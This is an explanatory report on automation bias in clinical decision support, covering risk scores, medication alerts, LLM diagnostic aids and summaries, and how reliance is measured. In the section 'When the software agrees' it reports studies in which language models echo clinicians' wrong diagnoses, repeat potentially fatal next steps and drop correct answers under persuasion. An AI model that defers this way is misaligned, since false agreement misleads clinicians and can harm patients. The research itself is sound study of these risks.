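# How biased risk scores and AI-generated prompts can steer clinicians' judgment

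## What the signals are and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own judgment and search for information. Most research on it comes from aviation and industrial process control. It became a medical concern as hospitals adopted software that processes patient records and shows clinicians a signal, which may be a risk score, an alert, a suggested diagnosis or a written summary. If the signal is wrong, or is biased against one group of patients, the error can affect diagnosis and treatment unless somebody catches it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from decision-makers to reviewers. Clinicians increasingly accept, reject or revise what software produces, often with little insight into how it reached its output.

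Such a signal is also called a "prompt". Here the word means a suggestion that the software shows to the clinician, not the text that a user types into a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce more of it).

### One patient, four signals

Take an invented patient, a 74-year-old woman on a general medical ward. She has pneumonia, and she takes simvastatin for her cholesterol.

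When a nurse enters a patient's vital signs, a number beside the patient's name may soon change. This number is a deterioration score. Hundreds of hospitals use one called the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the health-record company Epic Systems. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the index as a logistic regression, a formula that weights each measurement and combines them into an estimate of risk. Every 15 minutes it turns 31 measures from the record into a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 sent an automatic alert to the patient's nurse and physician, with instructions to meet and go through a checklist. The hospital chose that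 threshold because precision and recall were both 20% there. This means that about one in five flagged patients went on to deteriorate, and that the flag identified only about one in five of the patients who did, so a score below 65 offers little reassurance.

How far a clinician can check such a number depends on the product. As of 2021, Epic had not published details of the index's structure, parameters or training, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. The National Early Warning Score, which the UK's Royal College of Physicians published in 2012, is public. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* lists its inputs as respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness, so a nurse who doubts the total can recalculate it at the bedside.

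At ten the doctor orders clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise simvastatin to harmful levels in the blood, and a medication alert opens on her screen. The alert follows a rule that flags an order for either drug if the patient already takes the other. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) points out that rule-based systems behave predictably, and a pharmacist can correct a bad rule by hand. For the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system with the typical layout. The alert appears once the doctor enters the prescription, with a general warning above the specifics. She can remove the drug, or override the alert by giving a reason and prescribe it anyway. A link opens the drug's entry in a standard reference work.

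In the afternoon the patient's pulse becomes irregular. A nurse records an electrocardiogram, and the machine prints "atrial fibrillation" above the trace. This is a suggested diagnosis, and anyone who can read the trace can check it. But some machine-learning programs, particularly those that use artificial neural networks, give predictions that nobody can readily explain in terms of the inputs. Challen and colleagues note that, for images, developers can add a map of the areas that contributed most to the result.

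Newer diagnostic tools write an answer and attach sources to it. Suppose the patient also develops a rash and the doctor asks an assistant like CORA, a research system for skin disease that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) developed and tested in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches a store of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. If the passages it finds are insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in all. A language model then writes an answer from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used. Physicians in the study saw the answer beside those passages, with relevant sentences highlighted.

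At the evening handover, the incoming doctor opens a chart summary in which a language model has condensed the notes, results and letters in the record into a few paragraphs. Some products include links back to the notes, but the summary doesn't show what the model left out. If the day's notes mention muscle pain, a possible sign of simvastatin toxicity, and the summary does not, she has to open the record to find out.

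### Automation bias and its neighbours

If the doctor reads the printed words "atrial fibrillation" and never looks at the trace, she is showing automation bias even if the words are correct, because she has let the label replace her own reading.

A clinician who acts on a wrong label makes a commission error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants and heart rhythm drugs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines the term more narrowly, as acting on wrong advice despite already having information that contradicts it. The broader definition, acting on any wrong advice, is easier to measure and more common in experiments.

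An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the machine gave no warning, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared. Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine prescribing scenarios, each with one drug that was clearly unsafe for the patient. In some scenarios the software failed to flag the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

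The students missed the unsafe drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and in 77.8% with the faulty alerts. They withheld the safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert flagged it. Only the increases over the no-alert rates can count as an effect of the software, because errors the students made unaided were not automation bias. The results also come from students in a simulation, most of whom rated their own knowledge of medicines as no better than fair.

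Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely because it has usually been right. After months with a dependable deterioration score, a nurse may stop looking in on patients with low scores. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has been generally reliable, several tasks compete for their attention, and the shift is nearly over. Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed a single account of both based on attention.

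Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or diagnosis one sees, whether or not it comes from software. If a referral letter gives "anxiety" as the cause of a patient's breathlessness, the emergency doctor may go on treating anxiety as the leading explanation after blood tests point to a clot in the lung. A risk score can act as an anchor in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) contrasts clinicians who form their own hypotheses first and treat the software's output as one item of evidence with clinicians who anchor on the output and settle any disagreement by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale, not as observed types of people.

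Anchoring and automation bias can lead to the same wrong decision in different ways. An anchored doctor may examine all the information and still adjust her judgment too little, while in the simplest form of automation bias she does not examine it. The distinction is not always clear, because Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, which researchers have described as "looking but not seeing".

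### Random error, systematic bias and the reasonable follower

Errors in a signal can be random. A mistyped respiratory rate raises one patient's score and lowers another's, and nobody can predict which patients will be affected. Systematic bias is error that runs in one direction for a kind of patient, condition or product. Challen and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney injury that came to overestimate risk, giving more and more false positives as the condition became rarer in the hospital's patients.

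Whether a machine's errors are random or follow a pattern affects how a clinician should use its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains why. If all the errors are random, no one can tell the good advice from the bad, so a person should always follow the machine if it is better than them on average and never if it is worse. If some of the errors follow a pattern, a person who recognises it can judge case by case and may do better than either the person or the machine would alone.

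That argument assumes the clinician can see the pattern. A ward doctor may see only a handful of the affected patients in a month, and she seldom learns whether each prediction was right. If the model is also opaque, she has little information that could reveal the bias. So even a competent clinician may miss a bias that she could correct if she were better informed.

Agreeing with a machine is not in itself automation bias. A doctor may have reached the same conclusion independently, or checked the advice and found it sound. She may also follow a score deliberately because she knows it outperforms her at that task, which is a defensible judgment. Schemmer and colleagues separate reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, and note that a person can follow advice without trusting the adviser. Researchers therefore speak of over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice,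 and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses both terms and treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Counting how often clinicians agree with the software does not measure that ability.

### Measuring reliance: RAIR and RSR

To find out what advice changed, a researcher has to know what the clinician would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They set aside the cases in which the first decision and the advice agree, since those cannot show whom the participant relied on. From the disagreements they calculate two shares:

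- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person adopted it ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong.

Both range from 0 to 1, and ideally both would equal 1. In an invented example, a doctor judges 100 cases and gets 70 right on her own, while the advice is right in 80.

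| Her first judgment | Advice | Cases | Her final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 right |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 10 right, 4 wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 15 right, 9 wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 wrong |

Her RAIR is 15 ÷ 24, or 62.5%, and her RSR is 10 ÷ 14, or 71.4%. She finishes with 56 + 10 + 15 = 81 right answers, a net gain of 11. She corrected 15 errors but also made four harmful reversals, changing a correct judgment to a wrong one after seeing the advice. A hospital that tracked only her accuracy would not know that four patients she would have diagnosed correctly without the advice got a wrong diagnosis.

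If she had followed the machine's advice every time, she would have had 80 right answers and changed 14 of her own correct answers to wrong ones. Her reliance counts as appropriate under the definition that Schemmer and colleagues propose, because her 81 right answers beat both the 70 she got alone and the machine's 80. If she had told right advice from wrong every time, she would have reached 94.

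Whether advice helps depends on both these shares and how often each kind of disagreement comes up. In an online experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, members of the public judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and by design half of the advice they saw was wrong. Those who saw advice without explanations had an RSR of 71.9%, almost the same as the invented doctor's, but a RAIR of only 29.6%. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%.

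Physicians who used CORA behaved much more like the invented doctor. Chanda and colleagues gave 46 of them 16 dermatology questions each, and average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%, though the RSR rests on only 48 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 51.0% to 78.4%. The researchers interpret this as discriminating reliance because, they argue, automation bias would produce a high RAIR and an RSR near zero. That is a demanding standard for detecting automation bias. Pooled figures can hide a subset of questions on which physicians deferred almost every time, and the researchers caution that the overall rates do not show when self-reliance failed.

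The method is also limited because clinicians must commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas on a ward the score or summary often comes first. A doctor who has just worked through a case herself has already done the searching that automation bias would have led her to skip, so these experiments may well understate the problem. They also provide little evidence about omission errors unless the researcher counts the absence of an alert as advice.

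### Three views

One view is that hospitals cannot rely on clinicians to catch flawed signals, because people watch a machine less closely as it proves dependable and other work competes for their attention. A second is that clinicians ignore good advice too often, and that more harm comes from errors they could have corrected, like the nine in the example, than from reversals. A third is that whether clinicians miss flawed signals or ignore good ones depends on the signal's timing, its wording and the evidence that comes with it.

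People who hold these views disagree about how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment, and about whether a systematic bias in a score reaches patients' care or stops with the clinician. They also disagree about whether a summary can steer a decision without recommending anything, and whether effects found with written cases appear in working hospitals and clinics. The answers also affect who is responsible, because the more a signal's form influences decisions, the harder it is to hold the clinician alone accountable for a decision that a designer helped to shape.

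## The case that clinicians cannot be relied on to catch a flawed signal

Hospitals generally count on the clinician who reads a signal to notice when it is wrong. Some physicians and safety researchers think this is a mistake. They believe that people, however skilled, are bad at catching a usually reliable machine's occasional errors while also looking after patients.

In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI* (2023), a JAMA editorial, Rohan Khera, Melissa Simon and Joseph Ross argue that clinicians cannot be relied on to catch a flawed signal. The editorial accompanied an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which hospital clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. In passages that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes, the three accept that deferring to a model may benefit patients for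 whom it performs well, but say it may harm patients for whom the model is inaccurate. They expect the usual time pressure of clinical work to compound the errors. If they are right, a hospital can't keep the benefit and avoid the harm just by asking clinicians to be careful, because both result from deferring to the model.

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that human vigilance is too unreliable to depend on. They would keep the clinician's check, and suggested ways to design systems so that it works better.

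Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, add that a clinician may go along with an error she has noticed. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the flag wouldn't be automation bias, since she trusts her own examination, but the result for the patient would be the same.

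### How attention moves away from the evidence

Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the machine for their attention. A nurse who checks on low-scoring patients less often has more time for the others, and on most days this is the right choice.

When errors are rare, finding each one takes a lot of checking. Suppose a tool that summarises records makes a serious error in one summary out of 200, and it takes two minutes to check a summary against the record. A doctor who checks every summary spends over six and a half hours for each error she finds. AHRQ points out that hospitals often buy these tools to reduce the burden on clinicians, who may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*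 worried instead that clinicians would check everything, such as each area of a chest X-ray that the software highlights, and that the checking would become a demanding job of its own.

Once the machine offers an answer, the search for evidence tends to stop, especially if the answer is what the doctor suspected anyway.

Even if a doctor opens the test results, she may be "looking but not seeing". Hospitals therefore can't treat a log showing that she opened them as proof that she considered them.

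Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether clinicians notice when a good aid starts to fail. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Its accuracy then fell from 90% in the first ten sounds to 60%, then 50%, then zero. When it reached zero, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

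Afterwards, six participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a change. Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half the participants judged each sound before seeing the AI's suggestion. The accuracy of these first judgments didn't fall, but the participants lost accuracy when they revised their answers. Their confidence in their first judgments also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and the researchers tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

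Still, every suggestion in the final block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means that participants rejected more than half of them. They caught many individual errors without realising that the system had broken down. The decline was also much steeper than a hospital would usually see. The experiment shows that people can miss a large change, but because errors were common by the end, it doesn't test the claim that rare errors are harder to catch.

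### When outcomes contradict the signal

Clinicians might still learn that a signal is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) examined this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

Each physician imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. For each of 60 fictitious patients, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI label described 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were false, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

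| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

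In the first experiment, the false labels led physicians to give an effective drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered. The treatment rates imply about 19 recoveries out of 30 in that group and 14 out of 30 in the other. A physician who only counted recoveries would have thought the labels were correct. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups.

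That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment. The drug did nothing, so about 21 of the 30 patients in each group could be expected to recover whatever the physician did. The ratings still differed by about 20 points. The physicians probably gave too much weight to patients who received the drug and recovered (roughly 16 in one group and 8 in the other) and too little to those who recovered without it. Psychologists call this an illusion of causality, in which people believe a treatment works because treatment and recovery often occur together.

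In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither had a significant effect on how often the physicians gave the drug, so the problem did not seem to be confined to those who were enthusiastic about AI.

The experiments had no group of physicians who saw the patients without labels, or with labels from another source, so they can't show that an AI label misleads physicians more than any other label would. The same team had earlier found the same pattern in internet volunteers, without presenting the classification as the work of an AI. The lack of an unlabeled group matters in the second experiment too. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so only the difference between the two groups' ratings can be attributed to the labels.

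The setting was also artificial. The physicians, who reported their own profession on a recruitment website, had no patient histories, knew nothing about the disease, and were not told whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, so deferring may have been sensible. Vinas and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference, but reply that the physicians should at least have rated the drug according to the recoveries they saw. This is a good reply because a physician can follow a protocol without believing that a useless drug works.

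### When the software agrees

A doctor who is unsure can ask a language model for a second opinion. If she mentions her own diagnosis first, the answer may partly reflect it, and she may take the agreement as independent confirmation.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much models pick up from an expert's input. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed the case alone, then again with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which the model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

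With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, although part of the gain came from simply repeating the list. When the researchers substituted a list that omitted the correct diagnosis, as an inexperienced clinician's might, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop varied widely by model. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

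The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once over 20 runs of each case. Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

A clinician's seniority also affects whether a model adopts her answer. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 exam-style questions together with an answer from a clinician. When that answer differed from the one Claude Sonnet 5 had given alone, the model switched to it in 3.5% of cases if the prompt attributed it to a medical student and in 14.4% if the prompt attributed it to a specialist. In another test, the researchers told the models that their correct answers were wrong and supplied invented clinical reasoning for an incorrect one. The models gave up about 30% of their correct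 answers. A model is therefore more likely to agree with a specialist's mistake than with a student's, and especially likely to agree with a mistake that is well argued.

Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right in 70 cases out of 100. An independent adviser agrees with her in 56 of those 70 cases and in only 3 of the 30 where she is wrong. She is right in 56 of the 59 cases where they agree, or 95%, so agreement should reassure her. Now suppose the adviser tends to repeat what she says, and agrees in 69 of the 70 cases and 27 of the 30. She is then right in 69 of the 96 cases where they agree, or 72%, so she learns almost nothing from agreement, though it may look the same on her screen as the independent adviser's.

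Neither study observed clinicians reading the models' answers, so the effect on their decisions is an inference. Much of the problem may also be avoidable. For models that tend to conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's analysis before giving it the clinician's. When they added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, the correct diagnosis appeared at least about as often as when the model worked alone, even with the misleading list, in the three models they tested. A model that resists persuasion has its own drawback. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5 kept more of its correct diagnoses when challenged but accepted far fewer valid corrections.

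### Lost skill

Clinicians also need skill to catch an error, and some researchers worry that this skill fades when they rely heavily on software to detect problems. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can develop into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began routinely using an AI detection aid. Sánchez reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

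This was an observational before-and-after study, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the drop. Sánchez classes such evidence as a signal that needs further testing, and there is little other evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that the studies it covered rarely discussed loss of skill and had not evaluated it in a systematic, prospective way.

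Even if the drop is real, the cause may be a change of habit. A doctor used to software marking suspicious areas may search less actively when it is off, but still recognise an adenoma when she looks straight at one. The result also does not show whether she would catch an adenoma that the software missed. Detection improves with the aid switched on, rising from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes. The case for worrying about lost skill therefore depends on how often doctors have to work without the aid and how often they would need to correct it.

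### From cockpits and laboratories to hospital wards

Much of the theory behind this view comes from other industries. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the auto-throttle to control their speed as they approached San Francisco. They didn't realise they had set it up wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. The accident resembles an omission error on a ward, but the pilots had an airspeed indicator in front of them and only minutes to read it. A doctor rarely has an instrument that shows the correct diagnosis, but often has days in which a colleague or a new test result may reveal the mistake.

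Laboratory studies leave out most of the conditions clinicians work under. In a typical design, such as the one in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, people work with a machine that is correct for a while, and the researchers then study its first failure. Those who doubt clinicians' vigilance can answer that it is harder to stay alert in a hospital. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight more difficult than it was in the quiet room they used for their study. That seems likely, but clinicians in a hospital also have information that the experiments withheld, such as the patient's history and general appearance. We can't tell from these studies whether the added strain or the added information matters more.

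It's also uncertain how much a warning would help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that a warning reduced the bias non-experts picked up in experiments using a simulated medical task. But the medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues received a similar warning and still missed most of the unflagged unsafe drugs.

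According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA goes further, arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, adding a human to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. The heart-sound experiment gives some support both for and against this view. When the system was 90% accurate, participants using it reached only 81%, so their involvement reduced accuracy. When the system was always wrong, participants still got 58% of the answers right, whereas following it would have produced none. They were a poor safeguard but much better than none, and a hospital can't always know in advance when the system will fail.

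Most of those who doubt that clinicians will catch a flawed signal want other people to share the checking. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can monitor a system's results across many patients, so they may detect a bias that no single doctor would see. A policy expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared relying on the physician alone to sending a whole soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises proposals by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. He would give clinicians a limited and clearly defined part in oversight, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate some systems on the assumption that no clinician will be constantly checking them.

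## The case that clinicians discount good advice too often

Decades before hospitals had AI, psychologists complained that clinicians trusted their own judgment too much. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

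A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, but a tired doctor may not. Formulas can also combine more information. Sánchez notes that working memory holds about four items at once, while the Epic Deterioration Index combines 31 measures.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Doctors often have information like this. For example, a patient may have told her doctor that she stopped taking her tablets a week ago, and the record may not show it. People who think clinicians discount good advice too often accept that such exceptions exist, but believe clinicians see them in far too many cases.

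### Alerts that doctors dismiss

The clearest evidence seems to come from medication alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, depending on the study. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found that clinicians followed the software's advice 17% to 74% of the time in the trials that measured how often they did so.

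But an override isn't always a mistake. If only one alert in ten matters, a doctor is right to dismiss the other nine. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden just over half. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function. An overall override rate wouldn't show this difference between types of alert.

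The useless alerts probably contribute to the wrong overrides through alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many that don't matter. When the doctor on the general ward orders clarithromycin for her patient on simvastatin, the warning she sees looks much like the dozen she may have already dismissed about allergies that the patients didn't really have.

Clinicians may also stop consulting a tool they have to open themselves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that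 a doctor would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 14% chance eight hours later.

Yesil blames fatigue and workload. Doctors may also have tried the tool while it was new and then kept it for the cases where it helped, since the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Even an accurate tool can't help patients if their doctor never opens it, but the study doesn't show that patients lost anything when doctors didn't use this one. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

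### When the model alone outscores the doctor using it

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late 2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

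Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 was better at diagnosis than the doctors and that the doctors had ignored its advice.

The trial doesn't establish that physicians rejected good advice. Goh and colleagues wrote and refined the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and 16 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used such tools less than once a month or never. These physicians may simply have received worse answers. The scoring also gave no points for a missing answer, which probably favoured a model that can list every relevant finding in seconds. The researchers suggested that better prompting might help, and cautioned against using the model without a physician, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised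 the information in the cases.

Later trials were more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on decisions about managing patients' care rather than on diagnosis. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Everett and colleagues, in *From Tool to Teammate*, responded to the 2024 result by building a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, report that physicians did better with this version than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

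Reviews show a similar pattern. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the pairings beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. Bokov and colleagues add that the 2026 meta-analyses of language models found an average benefit for clinicians, but that results varied widely between studies and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

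### How much weight radiologists gave to AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much doctors' opinions moved when they saw good advice and how much those opinions should have moved, neither of which the earlier results show. The 227 participants were professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals.

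The radiologists read old chest X-rays from Stanford under four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with predictions from an AI model called CheXpert, or with both the history and the predictions. CheXpert, which was trained on about 224,000 X-rays, estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities without access to the patient's history. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

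CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The predictions did influence the participants, whose own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to CheXpert's when they could see them. Seeing the predictions made participants more accurate when CheXpert was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

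To find out why, the researchers needed to know what the same radiologist thought of the same X-ray with and without the AI. They had 33 radiologists read every case four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers then fitted this equation to the answers:

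log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how often the AI makes such a prediction when the abnormality is present divided by how often it does so when the abnormality is absent. A perfect reasoner would give the AI's evidence and her own reading a weight of 1 each, after adjusting the AI's evidence for anything she already knew. The radiologists' weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. With a weight of 0.26, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect.

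They also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%, then the AI gives 40%, which looks like evidence for the abnormality because it is double the 20% base rate. If the AI had examined something she hadn't, such as a blood test, the two estimates together would justify a probability of about 80%. If she weighted the two estimates as the radiologists in the experiment did, she would raise her estimate to only about 65%.

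But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow. If the AI usually gives 70% when she says 60%, then 40% is low and should make her less confident. Instead, she raises her estimate. On average, the participants made this mistake when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how this mistake would affect a radiologist's answer. Error is the gap, from 0 to 100 points, between the radiologist's stated probability and the panel's verdict.

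| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her in the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Moves her in the right direction, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Moves her in the wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The large improvement in a quarter of the readings roughly cancels the smaller losses in the rest, which explains why average accuracy hardly changed.

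The experiment supports the claim that experts discount good advice. Radiologists gave the AI much less weight than they gave their own reading in all three versions of the equation that the researchers tested. Hostility to AI doesn't seem to be the reason, since only 16% of the radiologists thought the model was inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave too little weight to the AI, although it was often more accurate than they were.

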